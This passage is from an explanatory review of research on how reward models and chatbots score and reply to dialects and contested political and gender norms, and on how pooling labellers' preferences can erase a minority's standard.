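Here $p$ is Gemma's probability for a token and $q$ is Llama's. Of about 85,500 tokens, "Freedom" scored highest and "Love" scored second lowest, above only a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Llama model with a Gemma model. The models ranged from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters.

The strongest evidence comes from reward models that Christian and colleagues trained themselves, using identical data and settings and changing only the starting model. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the Llama and Gemma versions narrowed early, then levelled off about a third of the way through training and never closed. On a second dataset, they trained with 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons. More data shrank the gap, and it took roughly 100,000 comparisons to remove most of it. A reward model built on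 Alibaba's Qwen still differed from the other two after that many comparisons. Another team's Llama and Gemma reward models still showed a striking gap after more than 630,000 comparisons, though that team used a method designed to preserve more of the original language model.

Part of a reward model's standard therefore comes from the language model it started as, and not from the people who gave the preferences. Models trained on the same choices by the same people still ranked values differently. The likely reason, as with rare dialect forms, is that labellers seldom choose between an answer that appeals to freedom and one that appeals to love, so the data does little to change the ranking the model already had.

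The evidence for *pretraining* is less direct because the training runs began with instruction-tuned models, which Meta and Google had already shaped after pretraining. It depends on the word probabilities in the earlier versions. One-word answers are also very different from what chatbots write, although the earlier work found similar patterns in somewhat longer answers.

### Replies on which raters disagree

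*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) studied replies that people disagree about. It collected 31,250 human judgements of replies to 50 open-ended requests, such as one for a metaphor about time. Twenty-five people rated each of 750 replies from 1 to 5, and 25 people compared each of 500 pairs of replies. Most preference datasets have only a handful of labels per item, which is too few to distinguish a split opinion from a careless label.

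Six reward models and four LLM judges then scored the same replies. Their scores correlated less with the average human rating among replies that people rated as similar in quality, and among replies that raters disagreed about most. Jiang and colleagues found this drop in both the ratings and the paired comparisons, and it persisted when they selected the subsets in other ways.

The method itself causes some of that drop. Suppose a grader's scores have a correlation of 0.50 with human ratings across all replies. If a researcher keeps only replies whose average ratings are spread half as widely, the usual formula for restricted range gives a correlation of about 0.28, even though the grader hasn't changed. Selecting for disagreement has a similar effect, because disagreement as measured here is greatest when raters use all five points equally. That gives an average of 3, so the most disputed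 replies have similar averages. The drop therefore doesn't establish that graders are worse at judging disputed replies.

When people consider two replies equally good on average, an ideal reward model would score them about equally. Real ones often score them differently, and training then amplifies the difference. When Jiang and colleagues asked 25 language models for a metaphor about time, most of the answers were versions of "time is a river" or "time is a weaver". Reward models could be one cause of this sameness, but the experiment did not test that. The disputes here are also mostly about taste, which is less contentious than politics.

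### Political positions

American liberals and conservatives disagree about abortion, gun control and taxes on the wealthy, and each side prefers arguments for its own position. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026), 7,434 Americans rated AI replies on 20 such issues. On a scale from 0 to 1, replies that argued the rater's own side averaged about 0.75, and replies that argued the other side averaged just under 0.5. These ratings show which group holds which norm, but they are not reward scores.

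The most direct test of reward models is in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay, Brannon and colleagues, 2024). The researchers had GPT-3.5 write 13,855 pairs of statements, each pairing a left-leaning statement with a right-leaning one on the same topic. All three public reward models they tested gave the left-leaning statements higher average scores, and the gap was widest for UltraRM, the largest of the three.

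The lean depended on the topic. The published regression implies that left-leaning statements scored about 1.4 points higher on climate change and 0.5 higher on LGBTQ+ rights, while right-leaning statements scored about 0.1 higher on taxation. These gaps are approximate because the three models score on different scales.

*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) seems to conflict with this. Elle had seven reward models, including UltraRM, score the possible answers to 493 questions from American opinion surveys, converted the scores into percentages and compared them with the answers of 60 social groups. The models came closest to people from the South and people with less formal education, which one would not expect of left-leaning graders.

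The conversion from rewards to percentages may explain some of the conflict. If two answers' rewards differ by 0.2, Elle's formula gives them 55% and 45%. With a model that ranks the answers identically but uses a scale ten times as wide, they get 88% and 12%. A model with a narrow scale will therefore resemble whichever group is most evenly divided, whatever that group believes. The statement pairs capture only which side leads, while Elle's measure also captures how opinion is spread. In Elle's tests, adding a description of a social group to the prompt barely moved the scores toward that group's opinions.

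LLM judges may score politically balanced text as left- or right-leaning. *PoliticsBench* (2026) reports that three judges placed a left-leaning reply at 50.1, a right-leaning one at −62.3 and a balanced one at 15.5, on a scale where positive numbers mean left. With only one balanced reply, it's hard to tell whether the judges or the reply was off-centre. But if the reply was balanced, a developer who used these judges to train a chatbot towards a score of zero would push it to the right of balance.

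### Language about gender

Many people now use *they* for a person whose gender they don't know, or for someone who has asked to be called *they*. *Do language models practice what they preach?* (2024) associates gender-neutral wording with progressive views of language. People with a more traditional view treat *they* as a plural and prefer *he* or *she* for one person.

Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, tested pronouns with sentences such as "The technician told the customer that he could pay with cash" and versions of them with *she* and *they*. Each comparison used 240 pairs. They ran the test first with only the start of the sentence as the prompt, then with an added instruction to complete it. The percentages below follow from their published log-odds.

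| Reward model | *They* over *he*, no instruction | *They* over *he*, with instruction | *They* over *she*, no instruction | *They* over *she*, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-8B | 41% | 57% | 58% | 64% |
| ArmoRM-8B | 57% | 62% | 53% | 65% |
| INF-ORM-70B | 33% | 55% | 41% | 51% |
| InternLM2-7B | 53% | 73% | 48% | 64% |
| Eurus-RM-7B | 86% | 87% | 83% | 74% |

With the instruction, all five models favoured *they* over both alternatives, though INF-ORM was almost even between *they* and *she*. Without it, the models split. Small differences mean little, because changing the batch size alone changed 2–20% of the verdicts. In some pairs, using *they* also changes *was* to *were*, which affected some models' choices. Since the sentences don't reveal the person's gender, *they* is a safe choice even for many people who dislike it in other contexts. The test doesn't cover the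 harder dispute over what to call a particular person who asks for *they*.

Scores on statements about transgender and nonbinary people show the opposite pattern. *The Root Shapes the Fruit* (Ovalle, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2024) used 15,600 pairs of texts to test eight chatbots trained by direct preference optimization. Each pair made the same insulting claim, such as being unfit for professional work, once about transgender or nonbinary people and once about people outside those groups. It took as the reward how much more probable this training had made each text. Seven of the eight chatbots gave the insult to transgender or nonbinary people the higher reward significantly more than half the time, and the eighth did so about half the time.

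All eight models learned from the same three preference datasets, but those built on Pythia, an older open model, chose that version in 51–72% of pairs, while those built on Llama chose it in 74–92%. The starting model made a large difference, as it did in the experiments on freedom and love. But this reward measures only what changed from the starting model, so preference training must have added to the lean.

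It is hard to tell whether these figures reflect a social norm, because the prompt asked which of two groups was "more likely", and both answers were insults. A model that had learned only that people say such things more often about transgender people would favour the same answers. Some of the claims, such as that a nonbinary identity isn't real, are still publicly disputed. Others are plain stereotypes, and a grader that favours them is wrong by almost anyone's standard.

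### Whether the left lean is just accuracy

Left-leaning statements may score higher because more of them are true, and Fulay and colleagues offer some support for this. They trained reward models only to prefer true statements to false ones, using three sizes of Pythia and four collections of facts. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the reward model still favoured left-leaning statements. Political content made up at most about 2% of the training data, and they had removed what they found. Differences in style between true and false statements seemed likely to explain the result for only one of the four collections.

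The results by topic are evidence against the accuracy explanation, though. The lean was strongest on labour unions, and on climate change it was not significantly different from the baseline. If these models leaned left because the left had the facts right, the lean should have been strongest on climate change, where one side often disputes established science. How much power unions should have is mostly a question of values, and scientific facts cannot make one answer more accurate. Stray and colleagues deliberately chose questions of value, such as whether to tax carbon rather than whether the climate is changing. The default replies of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama still pleased liberals more on average, while Grok's pleased both sides about equally.

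A reward model should score a true claim about the climate above a false one, whichever party likes it. This justifies part of the political lean in reward scores on climate, but none of the lean on most other topics.

### Whether the test items mislead

Artificial test items are a more serious worry. GPT-3.5 wrote the political statements, and it may have written better ones for the left. Small changes in format can also change results greatly. Ghazaryan and Dönmez had reward models choose between morally acceptable and unacceptable actions. INF-ORM chose correctly only 39% of the time when the prompt was "Is the following action morally acceptable," but 99.6% of the time when the prompt asked for a description of an acceptable action. The first result alone would have suggested that the model preferred unacceptable actions.

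Chatbots show similar effects. According to *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (2025), language models choose *they* more often when the prompt hints at a test of gender bias. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) reports that the answers of 66 models agreed with those of Swiss left-wing parties on a policy questionnaire but moved to the centre on actual ballot proposals.

The average left lean probably isn't an artefact of machine-written statements. The best evidence comes from Stray and colleagues, who used questions adapted from real Reddit posts, had people rather than a scale do the judging, and still found a liberal lean. The lean varied by issue, and on school vouchers and legal protection for hate speech, most default replies pleased conservatives more. But they tested finished chatbots, so their results can't show how much of the lean came from reward models.

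A reward model's lean on one test does not reliably predict its lean on another. UltraRM had the strongest left lean on political statements, but it also favoured stereotypes more than any of the other 26 models that Ghazaryan and Dönmez tested. It preferred the stereotyped continuation of a text over one that contradicted the stereotype in about 68% of pairs.

### From a lean to an enforced standard

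A reward model can enforce a norm on a chatbot only if the chatbot produces some replies that follow the norm and some that break it. Suppose a chatbot gives 10,000 balanced answers about taxes for every one that argues for a single side, and the reward model scores the partisan answer 0.4 higher. With $\beta = 0.1$, the exact solution multiplies the odds of the partisan answer by 55, which still leaves only about one for every 180 balanced answers. If the chatbot instead began with two equally likely answers, and the reward model scored the one that gave slightly more space to the left's arguments 0.4 higher, the other's probability would fall from 50% to about 2%. The lean probably has most of its effect on choices of emphasis like these, which bare political statements and one-word answers don't test.

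None of these studies trained a chatbot with a politically leaning reward model and measured whether its answers shifted politically. An easier first step would be to sample many replies from one chatbot to real political questions, have a reward model pick the best, and ask people on both sides whether they approve of the chosen replies more or less than of the average reply.

Even a reward model that always picked the balanced reply would enforce a disputed norm. In the survey by Stray and colleagues, balanced replies did well with both sides overall, but on abortion, conservatives' approval was 26 points lower for a balanced reply than for one that argued their side. One participant objected to a balanced reply about school vouchers because "There are not two sides of this coin".

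## What chat models write back to dialect speakers, and what speakers want

Users see a chatbot's replies, not the reward model's scores, and they can judge whether the chatbot understood them and whether its tone suits them. Chatbots mostly answer in standard American English, whatever variety the user writes in. Many researchers consider this harmful, but many dialect speakers say they prefer it.

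### Replies to ten varieties of English

In *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT*, an early large study, Fleisig, Smith and colleagues (2024) sent GPT-3.5 Turbo about 50 informal messages in each of ten varieties of English. They chose ten distinctive features of grammar or vocabulary for each variety and counted them in the messages and the replies. The totals for the messages ranged from 26 for Irish English to 295 for Standard American English.

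| Variety | Features in replies, as a share of those in messages |
|---|---|
| Standard American | 78% |
| Standard British | 72% |
| Indian | 16% |
| Nigerian | 13% |
| Kenyan | 10% |
| Irish | 4% |
| African American, Scottish and Singaporean | 3% each |
| Jamaican | 2% |

The British figure is misleading because eight of the nine British features that survived are also normal in SAE, so the model could keep them while writing American English. Spelling is a better test. About 45% of the British messages had distinctively British spelling, but only 5% of the replies did.

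The model's replies tended to keep more features of varieties from countries with larger populations, and Fleisig and colleagues take this as a sign that the amount of training text matters. In some cases the model was only repeating the writer's words, such as a Kenyan writer's mention of *nyama choma*, a dish of roasted meat.

Low figures in this table are not evidence of harm, because the researchers asked the model to answer a letter, and people who write to a friend in Scottish English don't expect a friend from Lagos to answer in it. To look for harm, they had native speakers rate replies on five-point scales. Compared with replies to the two standard varieties, replies to the other eight averaged 25% worse for demeaning content, 19% worse for stereotyping, 15% worse for condescension and 9% worse for comprehension. Raters also found them 10% more respectful, which is hard to reconcile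 with the other ratings. AAE speakers, however, saw no more stereotyping than speakers of the standard varieties did.

Speakers rated only replies to their own variety, so Jamaican and American raters judged different replies to different messages, and they may have used the scales differently. The study could have avoided this problem by having bidialectal raters judge replies to the same message written in two varieties.

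### When a model continues the user's own text

Switching dialects to finish someone's sentence is odd, though switching to answer them is normal. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* examines how six open models continue AAE text. For the study, researchers built a corpus called REAL-AAE from 17,479 AAE tweets. Google's Gemini translated each tweet into Standard American English (SAE), then back into AAE.

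The back-translations help to test whether a model reads the two dialects alike. Each model labelled every version of a tweet as positive, negative or neutral. The researchers kept the tweets where the original and the back-translation got the same label and native speakers found the back-translation natural. They then measured how often the SAE version got that label too:

$$\text{score} = P\left(y_{\text{SAE}} = y_{\text{AAE}} \mid y_{\text{AAE}} = y_{\text{back}}\right)$$

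Here $y$ is the label the model gives each version. Suppose a model gives the original and the back-translation the same label for 80 tweets, and gives the SAE version that label for 60 of them. The score is 60/80, or 0.75. If the translation into SAE had lost a tweet's tone, the back-translation would probably have lost it too, and the tweet would have dropped out of the score.

Scores ranged from 0.87 for Gemma-3 down to 0.53 for Llama-3.1-70B, so the label differed between dialects for 13% to 48% of these tweets. The low end probably reflects more than dialect, because Llama often changed its label between two AAE versions of the same tweet. Two random guesses among three labels would match at least a third of the time.

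The researchers also split each tweet in two and asked the models whether an AAE or an SAE ending better continued the opening. After an AAE opening, Microsoft's Phi-4 chose the SAE ending 60% of the time. "Silently correct" is a strong description of this result, because no model edited anyone's text. SAE endings were also easier for all six models to predict, but this may partly reflect who wrote them. People wrote the AAE tweets and Gemini wrote the SAE versions, and machine-written text tends to be more predictable to language models. Comparing the SAE endings with back-translated AAE, which Gemini also wrote, would separate the effect of dialect from that of authorship.

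In all six models, the preference for SAE was strongest in tweets with negative concord, where two or more negative words express a single negation, as in *ain't nobody*. Markers before the verb, such as *done* in *she done finished*, also had a fairly strong effect, and habitual *be* had a weaker one. The paper calls these features triggers, but the researchers sorted existing tweets by feature and did not add or remove one feature at a time. Tweets with negative concord may also contain more nonstandard words, which could explain the stronger preference.

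### Steering a model toward the user's dialect

The same researchers tried to change the preference with activation steering, which adjusts a model's internal state while it runs without changing its weights. Each layer of a language model produces a list of numbers, called activations, as it processes text. The researchers recorded these for 7,000 pairs of AAE and SAE texts, subtracted the SAE activations from the AAE ones, and averaged the differences at each layer to get a direction $v_l$ that points from SAE toward AAE.

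They then looked for the layers that matter most. They scrambled the model's input at the AAE features, restored the original activations one layer at a time, and picked the four layers whose restoration did most to bring back a preference for AAE endings. When the model runs, the method adds a little of the AAE direction at each of those layers:

$$h'_l = h_l + s\,w_l\,v_l$$

Here $h_l$ is the layer's activations, $w_l$ is larger for layers that mattered more, and $s$ sets the overall strength. The table gives the percentage of AAE openings for which each model chose the AAE ending. The fine-tuned versions had extra training on endings that match the dialect of the opening.

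| Model | Unchanged | Fine-tuned | Steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 39.3 | 45.1 | 58.3 |
| Phi-3 | 32.6 | 42.7 | 56.9 |
| Mistral | 29.5 | 41.6 | 50.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 43.8 | 50.9 | 66.2 |
| Gemma-3 | 42.9 | 51.8 | 61.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 41.3 | 53.7 | 65.4 |

Steering beat fine-tuning on every model and also beat prompting, with or without examples. It barely changed how often the models chose SAE endings after SAE openings. Three native AAE speakers on the research team compared steered and unsteered text without knowing which was which. They judged the steered text the better dialect match in 73% of cases and the unsteered text in 10%. They also judged the steered text to be exaggerated far less often than the unsteered text (5% against 35%).

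Unchanged Gemma-3 chose the AAE ending 63% of the time in the main audit but 43% here. The two tests used different samples of tweets, but that may not explain the gap, since Phi-4's figure changed by less than a point between them.

### American English by default

The same problem occurs in a milder form, without the stigma, with British and American spelling and vocabulary. Nayeem and Rafiei had ten chat models answer questions in about 50 words, then classified each answer as American or British with the same phrase test they had applied to pretraining text. When the prompt asked only for English, 66–79% of the answers were American, which fits the American lean of the training data. When it asked for British English, 30–70% still were.

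| Model | Encyclopedic questions, "English" | Encyclopedic questions, "British English" | Conversational questions, "English" | Conversational questions, "British English" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 79% | 45% | 77% | 35% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75% | 47% | 69% | 30% |
| StableLM-2-1.6B | 74% | 70% | 73% | 67% |

StableLM, which comes from a British developer, hardly responded to the request. It is very small, and the other two models that barely shifted were also small, so all three may just be poor at following instructions.

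The classifier must label every answer American or British, even one with no distinctive features. On news articles, its published error rates imply that it labeled about 10% of British passages American. GPT-4o's 45% is well above that, though short answers are probably harder to classify than news. The American default affects many people, since Fleisig and colleagues put the American share of ChatGPT's users at only 15%.

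### Asking a model to write a dialect

Ugwuanyi (2026) argues in *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes* that when users ask for a reply in their own variety of English, models tend to caricature it. When the linguist Maria Kuteeva asked ChatGPT-4 to put an academic abstract into Nigerian English, it exaggerated the variety's features and drew heavily on Nigerian Pidgin, which is not how Nigerian academics write abstracts. Ugwuanyi also cites the linguist Christian Mair, who observed that ChatGPT often slips back into American English after being asked for British English. These are individual examples, but Nayeem and Rafiei's figures support Mair's.

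Fleisig and colleagues tested imitation more systematically. When they told GPT-3.5 to match the style of the message, speakers of the eight non-standard varieties rated its replies 10% more stereotyping and 6% worse at comprehension than its ordinary replies. GPT-4's imitations were better at comprehension than GPT-3.5's but 14% more stereotyping. For American and British messages, stereotyping rose 39% from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, so GPT-4 may overdo any style it imitates. The researchers tested GPT-4 only with this instruction, so its ordinary replies may have been better.

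Reactions varied a lot. One Singaporean rater called a reply's exaggerated Singlish "slightly cringeworthy", while a Nigerian rater was glad that ChatGPT was "almost thinking and responding like people like me".

The best evidence against the caricature claim comes from Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues (2025), in *My LLM might Mimic AAE*. They showed three models a few authentic examples, then had them continue real interviews and tweets in AAE. 228 Black American annotators rated human and machine continuations, without knowing which were which, on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

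| Statement about the interview continuations | Human | GPT-4o mini | Llama 3 | Mixtral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contains AAE features | 0.18 | 1.18 | 0.86 | 0.72 |
| Sounds like something a Black American would say | 0.39 | 1.01 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Mocks how some Black Americans speak | −0.88 | −0.57 | −0.46 | −0.74 |

On average, annotators did not think the models were mocking anyone. The clearest exception was Llama's tweets, which averaged 0.14 for mockery, compared with −0.79 for real tweets. But the models used more AAE features than the real speakers did, so Ugwuanyi's criticism that they exaggerate is partly right, even though exaggeration apparently doesn't always come across as mockery.

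### What AAE speakers prefer

AAE speakers may not want a chatbot to use AAE, even when it does so convincingly. In *Finding A Voice*, Finch, Paek and colleagues (2025) had three language models rewrite the chatbot's side of 100 conversations in light, medium or heavy AAE. The conversations came from settings such as health care, customer service and social companionship. Twelve university students who regularly use AAE rated the results. The SAE version scored best on every quality that concerned the conversation, including warmth and similarity to the rater. Its lead was especially large on trustworthiness and on whether the chatbot suited its role.

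Heavy AAE did worst. It relied on respelling words to suggest pronunciation, more than three times per turn, and Finch and colleagues suspect this made it look exaggerated and offensive. The students also noticed that most of the models' AAE sounded like a young man's, although the prompt asked for a middle-aged woman.

The results were different for speech. Eight students rated spoken versions, and they preferred an African American voice with SAE wording to all the others, including a standard American voice saying the same words. A version with a little AAE in its wording also scored higher than the standard version on warmth and similarity to the rater. These students seem to have liked a chatbot that sounded like them but were wary of dialect in writing. This evidence is only suggestive because there were so few raters, all from one university.

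A much larger experiment with text chatbots had similar results. In *Not Like Us, Hunty* (Basoah, Reinecke and colleagues, 2025), 498 AAE speakers answered hard questions about short videos, such as the colour of a woman's watch. Each used one chatbot that wrote SAE and one that wrote AAE, and could accept the chatbot's suggested answer or rely on their own memory. They accepted the SAE chatbot's suggestions slightly more often (d = 0.12), trusted it slightly more (d = 0.19) and showed a clearer preference for it (d = 0.44). Another 487 participants, who use queer slang, did the same task with an SAE chatbot and one that used the slang, and had no overall preference.

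AAE speakers often gave practical reasons. In about 16% of their comments they called the SAE chatbot easy to understand, and in 12% they mentioned its formality. Some participants also saw AAE as bad English. Basoah and colleagues tagged 1.6% of the comments as "improper" and 2.6% as "unserious", and one participant wrote that the SAE chatbot sounded intelligent while the AAE one didn't seem to know "how to speak proper English". Others objected to a chatbot imitating AAE. One wrote that the AAE chatbot "sounds like a joke and not natural", and another disliked the idea "especially if it is being programmed by someone who isn't Black".

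Language models wrote the AAE in both Basoah's experiment, which used GPT-4, and Finch's, so neither can show whether people dislike chatbots using AAE at all or only dislike the way the models write it. Basoah's task was also unlike a casual chat, where AAE might be more welcome, though a fifth of Finch's conversations were with a social companion.

Sandoval and colleagues asked 104 Black Americans which dialect a model should use in seven scenarios, such as email, text messages and a personal assistant. They could choose always SAE, always AAE, automatic matching, a switch that the user controls, or no preference. Most answers favoured SAE or the switch. People leaned toward SAE for email and were more open to automatic matching in text messages, even though the model completes the user's own writing in both scenarios.

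*Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* summarizes another 2025 study led by Basoah, which found that Black users of AI writing tools felt alienated both when the tools failed to recognize AAE and when the tools imitated it.

### Speakers of German dialects

Most speakers of German dialects also speak Standard German, and in Switzerland dialect has high prestige. In *What Do Dialect Speakers Want?*, Blaschke, Purschke and colleagues (2024) asked 327 speakers of dialects and regional languages related to German which tools they would find useful.

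| Tool | Would find it useful if it understood dialect | Would find it useful if it answered in dialect |
|---|---|---|
| Voice assistant | 71% | 48% |
| Text chatbot | 52% | 34% |

Respondents were more interested in chatbots that understand their dialect than in ones that reply in it. The same seems to be true of AAE speakers, even though the dialects in this survey carry much less stigma in some regions. Speakers of Low German, a declining regional language, were more interested in dialect replies than other respondents in Germany and Austria were. People active in preserving their dialect were also more interested, and they made up about a third of the sample, so the survey probably overstates how much speakers in general want dialect replies.

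Some respondents worried that a machine would get their dialect wrong. Nearly two thirds opposed a standard spelling for their dialect, and 59% opposed a spellchecker, in several cases because it would replace their local forms with an arbitrary standard. A chatbot that writes dialect also has to choose a spelling, and if many people use the chatbot, its spelling could become the kind of standard that most respondents opposed.

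### Being understood, scored fairly and imitated

Part of the disagreement between researchers and speakers comes from treating different kinds of dialect matching as one. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* counts an AAE ending as the right match for an AAE opening. The study of conversational AAE goes further and argues that a model should adapt to the user's dialect unprompted, because having to ask burdens people these systems already serve badly. But one of the most popular choices in Sandoval's survey was a switch that the user controls, which is a way of asking.

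| What a speaker might want | How to test it | What speakers say |
|---|---|---|
| To be understood | Ask the same question in both varieties and compare the quality of the answers | Widely wanted, by 71% of German dialect speakers for voice assistants |
| To be scored fairly | Score the same content in both varieties when dialect has no task relevance | These surveys didn't ask |
| To be imitated | Count dialect features in the reply | Divided, and dependent on the setting and the quality of the imitation |

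Understanding dialect speakers, imitating their dialect and grading their writing are separate tasks, and a chatbot can do well on one and badly on another. Suppose a user writes, "My bread ain't rise, what I did wrong?" A chatbot that explains in Standard American English how to check the yeast has understood the user without imitating the dialect. If it instead recommends a different recipe in a reply full of *finna* and *ya feel me*, it has imitated the user but failed to help. We can't tell from either reply how an automated grader would score that user's own written explanation of why bread rises.

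Counting missing dialect features as harm therefore seems mistaken unless the user wanted them. Poor comprehension of a user's dialect is a harm whichever dialect they want in replies, and people who prefer replies in SAE may not want to write in SAE themselves to be understood.

Many speakers of African American English (AAE) want a chatbot to write Standard American English in formal settings, and reward models that favour it match that preference. Their scores can still be unfair, because the same models would mark down a good AAE reply that a user had asked for, and would mark down users' own AAE if a developer used them to score it. If AAE speakers supplied the preference data but saw only clumsy imitations of AAE, a reward model could learn to penalize AAE in general, even though the speakers disliked only the imitations.

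### What replies can't show about the reward model

A reward model, pretraining, example conversations and a developer's instructions can each lead a chatbot to reply consistently in Standard American English. The conversational study suggests a link to reward models, citing Mire and colleagues, but it didn't test the reward models behind the chatbots it used.

A chatbot's replies reveal little about which dialect its reward model prefers. Suppose a chatbot answers AAE speakers in SAE 99 times out of 100 before reward training. A reward model with no preference between the dialects would leave that figure unchanged. If the reward model instead scores AAE replies 0.2 higher, then with $\beta = 0.1$ the exact solution multiplies the odds of an AAE reply by $e^{2}$, or about 7.4, which raises its share from 1% to about 7%. The chatbot would still reply in SAE about 93% of the time, and an observer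 might well blame the reward model, even though it favours AAE.

A developer could settle the question by saving copies of the chatbot just before and just after reward training, sending both versions the same AAE messages, and having the reward model score AAE and SAE replies to each message. None of these studies of replies had access to both versions and the reward model.

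## What averaging does to a minority standard

Labellers can disagree about whether a reply in dialect is as good as one in the standard variety, but a reward model has to give each reply a single score. The usual training method pools all the labellers' choices, so the majority's preference can become almost a fixed rule for scoring.

### From 76% to 99.7%

Suppose a chatbot can answer a question in two ways that differ only in variety. Among the labellers, 80% prefer the standard reply with probability 0.9, and 20% prefer it with probability 0.2. (The 20% are people who like dialect replies, not everyone who speaks the dialect, since many speakers want the standard variety from a chatbot.) The standard reply therefore wins this share of all comparisons:

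$$0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.76$$

The Bradley–Terry formula gives a fitted reward difference of $\ln(0.76/0.24) = 1.15$, so the exact solution multiplies the starting odds of the standard reply by $e^{1.15/\beta}$. If the chatbot starts out equally likely to give either reply, it ends up as follows.

| $\beta$ | Odds of the standard reply | Share of standard replies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 to 1 | 76% |
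| 0.5 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 0.2 | 318 to 1 | 99.7% |

At $\beta = 1$, the chatbot reproduces the labellers' split. At $\beta = 0.2$, it gives the dialect reply about three times in a thousand, although that reply won nearly a quarter of the comparisons. In *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) prove that, when there are two replies, each reply's final probability is proportional to its starting probability times $p^{1/\beta}$, where $p$ is the share of comparisons it wins. They put the usual range of $\beta$ at 0.01 to 0.1, so the effect is usually stronger than the table shows.

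The example assumes that every labeller contributes equally, that the reward model fits the pooled choices exactly and that training reaches the exact solution. Real training usually stops before reaching that solution. On the other hand, many developers take a majority vote on each pair before they train the reward model. If five randomly chosen labellers voted on each pair in this example, the standard reply would win the majority vote on 91% of pairs, and the fitted difference would be 2.27 instead of 1.15.

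Exaggerating the majority's choice can be useful when the minority's choices are mistakes. Slocum and colleagues note that raters disagree 37% of the time in HH-RLHF, a preference dataset from Anthropic, and that much of this disagreement is thought to be random error. But the formula would remove the 24% of choices for dialect in the same way whether they were mistakes or considered preferences. Slocum and colleagues propose splitting the penalty in two so that developers can control the variety of replies separately. In theory this can make a chatbot match the labellers' split, but in their experiments quality fell near that setting, and a middle setting worked best.

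### What the pooled figure hides

A pooled figure of 76% in favour of the standard reply fits many different populations. Each person might choose it with probability 0.76, or 76% of people might always choose it and the rest never. If each labeller makes only one choice, the data look the same in every case.

Two choices from each labeller would tell these populations apart. Labellers would pick the standard reply both times in 66% of cases in the original example, 58% if everyone had the same mild preference, and 76% if the camps were fixed. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys proofs that two comparisons per person are enough, under fairly mild conditions, to recover the mix of preferences in a population.

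The difference matters if the developer wants to maximize average satisfaction. The majority's choices imply a reward difference of 2.20 in favour of the standard reply, and the minority's imply one of 1.39 in favour of dialect. Weighted by group size, the average is 1.48 in favour of the standard reply. Pooling gives 1.15, so it disadvantages the minority slightly less here than averaging the rewards would.

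The comparison reverses when the majority mildly prefers one reply and the minority strongly prefers the other. Suppose 80% of labellers prefer the standard reply with probability 0.65 and 20% prefer it with probability 0.02. The standard reply wins 52.4% of the pooled comparisons, but the average reward is 0.28 higher for the dialect reply. With $\beta = 0.1$, the chatbot would give the standard reply 72% of the time if it learned from the pooled choices and 6% of the time if it learned from the average reward.

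In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) give the example of a company that trains a college-admissions chatbot on its customers' preferences. Most customers are well off and slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, which help low-income American students pay for college, so the chatbot learns to leave them out. The few students who need a grant lose far more than the others gain, so maximizing average satisfaction would favor mentioning the grants. But Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that this approach also has a drawback, because it can let the people with the most extreme preferences decide the outcome.

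A developer can't switch to ranking by average reward just by collecting more anonymous comparisons. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves that no method can always recover that ranking without some information about who made which choice. Knowing only that the same person labelled two pairs is enough for an approximate correction.

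### Pooled preferences as a Borda count

With two replies, the one that wins more comparisons gets the higher reward. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that with three or more, the reward model ranks replies by their Borda count, which is the average probability that a labeller prefers a reply to the alternatives.

The proof is short. At the minimum of the loss, raising or lowering one reply's reward cannot improve the fit. That happens only when the win rate the model predicts for the reply, averaged over its rivals $z$, equals its actual average win rate:

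$$\text{Borda}(y) = \mathbb{E}_{z}\left[\sigma(r(y) - r(z))\right]$$

The right-hand side rises with $r(y)$, so a reply with a higher Borda count must have a higher reward. The theorem assumes unlimited data and a model that can assign any score to any reply.

Suppose the three replies are in formal SAE, relaxed SAE and AAE. Sixty percent of the labellers rank them in that order. The other 40% rank relaxed SAE first, then AAE, then formal SAE.

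| Reply | Against formal SAE | Against relaxed SAE | Against AAE | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal SAE | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Relaxed SAE | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| AAE | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Relaxed SAE gets the highest reward, even though 60% of labellers prefer the formal reply to it. The Borda count favours replies that few people dislike, so pooling does not always give the majority its first choice. If the developer had first taken a majority vote on each pair, the formal reply would have won both of its contests and received the highest reward. Halpern and colleagues identify this as a different voting rule, the Copeland rule. Whether the developer takes this vote, a step that looks like routine data cleaning, therefore determines which register the chatbot learns.

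The result also depends on which replies labellers see. If they never see the AAE reply, the formal reply beats the relaxed one 60 to 40. This is the more likely situation because AAE is so scarce in real preference data. Shirali and colleagues describe a case in which raising one reply's share of the candidates from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two.

Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that labellers may also gain by misreporting their preferences. If the 60% falsely claimed to prefer AAE to relaxed SAE, the relaxed reply's Borda count would fall to 40%, and the majority's favourite would win.

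Critics often complain that the Borda count rewards bland compromises. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, a third of users strongly want long summaries, a third strongly want short ones, and a third slightly prefer medium ones. Medium summaries rank first, although long and short ones both have a higher average reward. Their lead is small, since they win only 50.3% of comparisons against either rival. If the chatbot starts out writing all three lengths equally often and $\beta = 0.1$, it would write medium summaries about 36% of the time under the pooled reward, compared with about 2% under the average reward. The larger change is therefore that the pooled reward barely distinguishes the three lengths.

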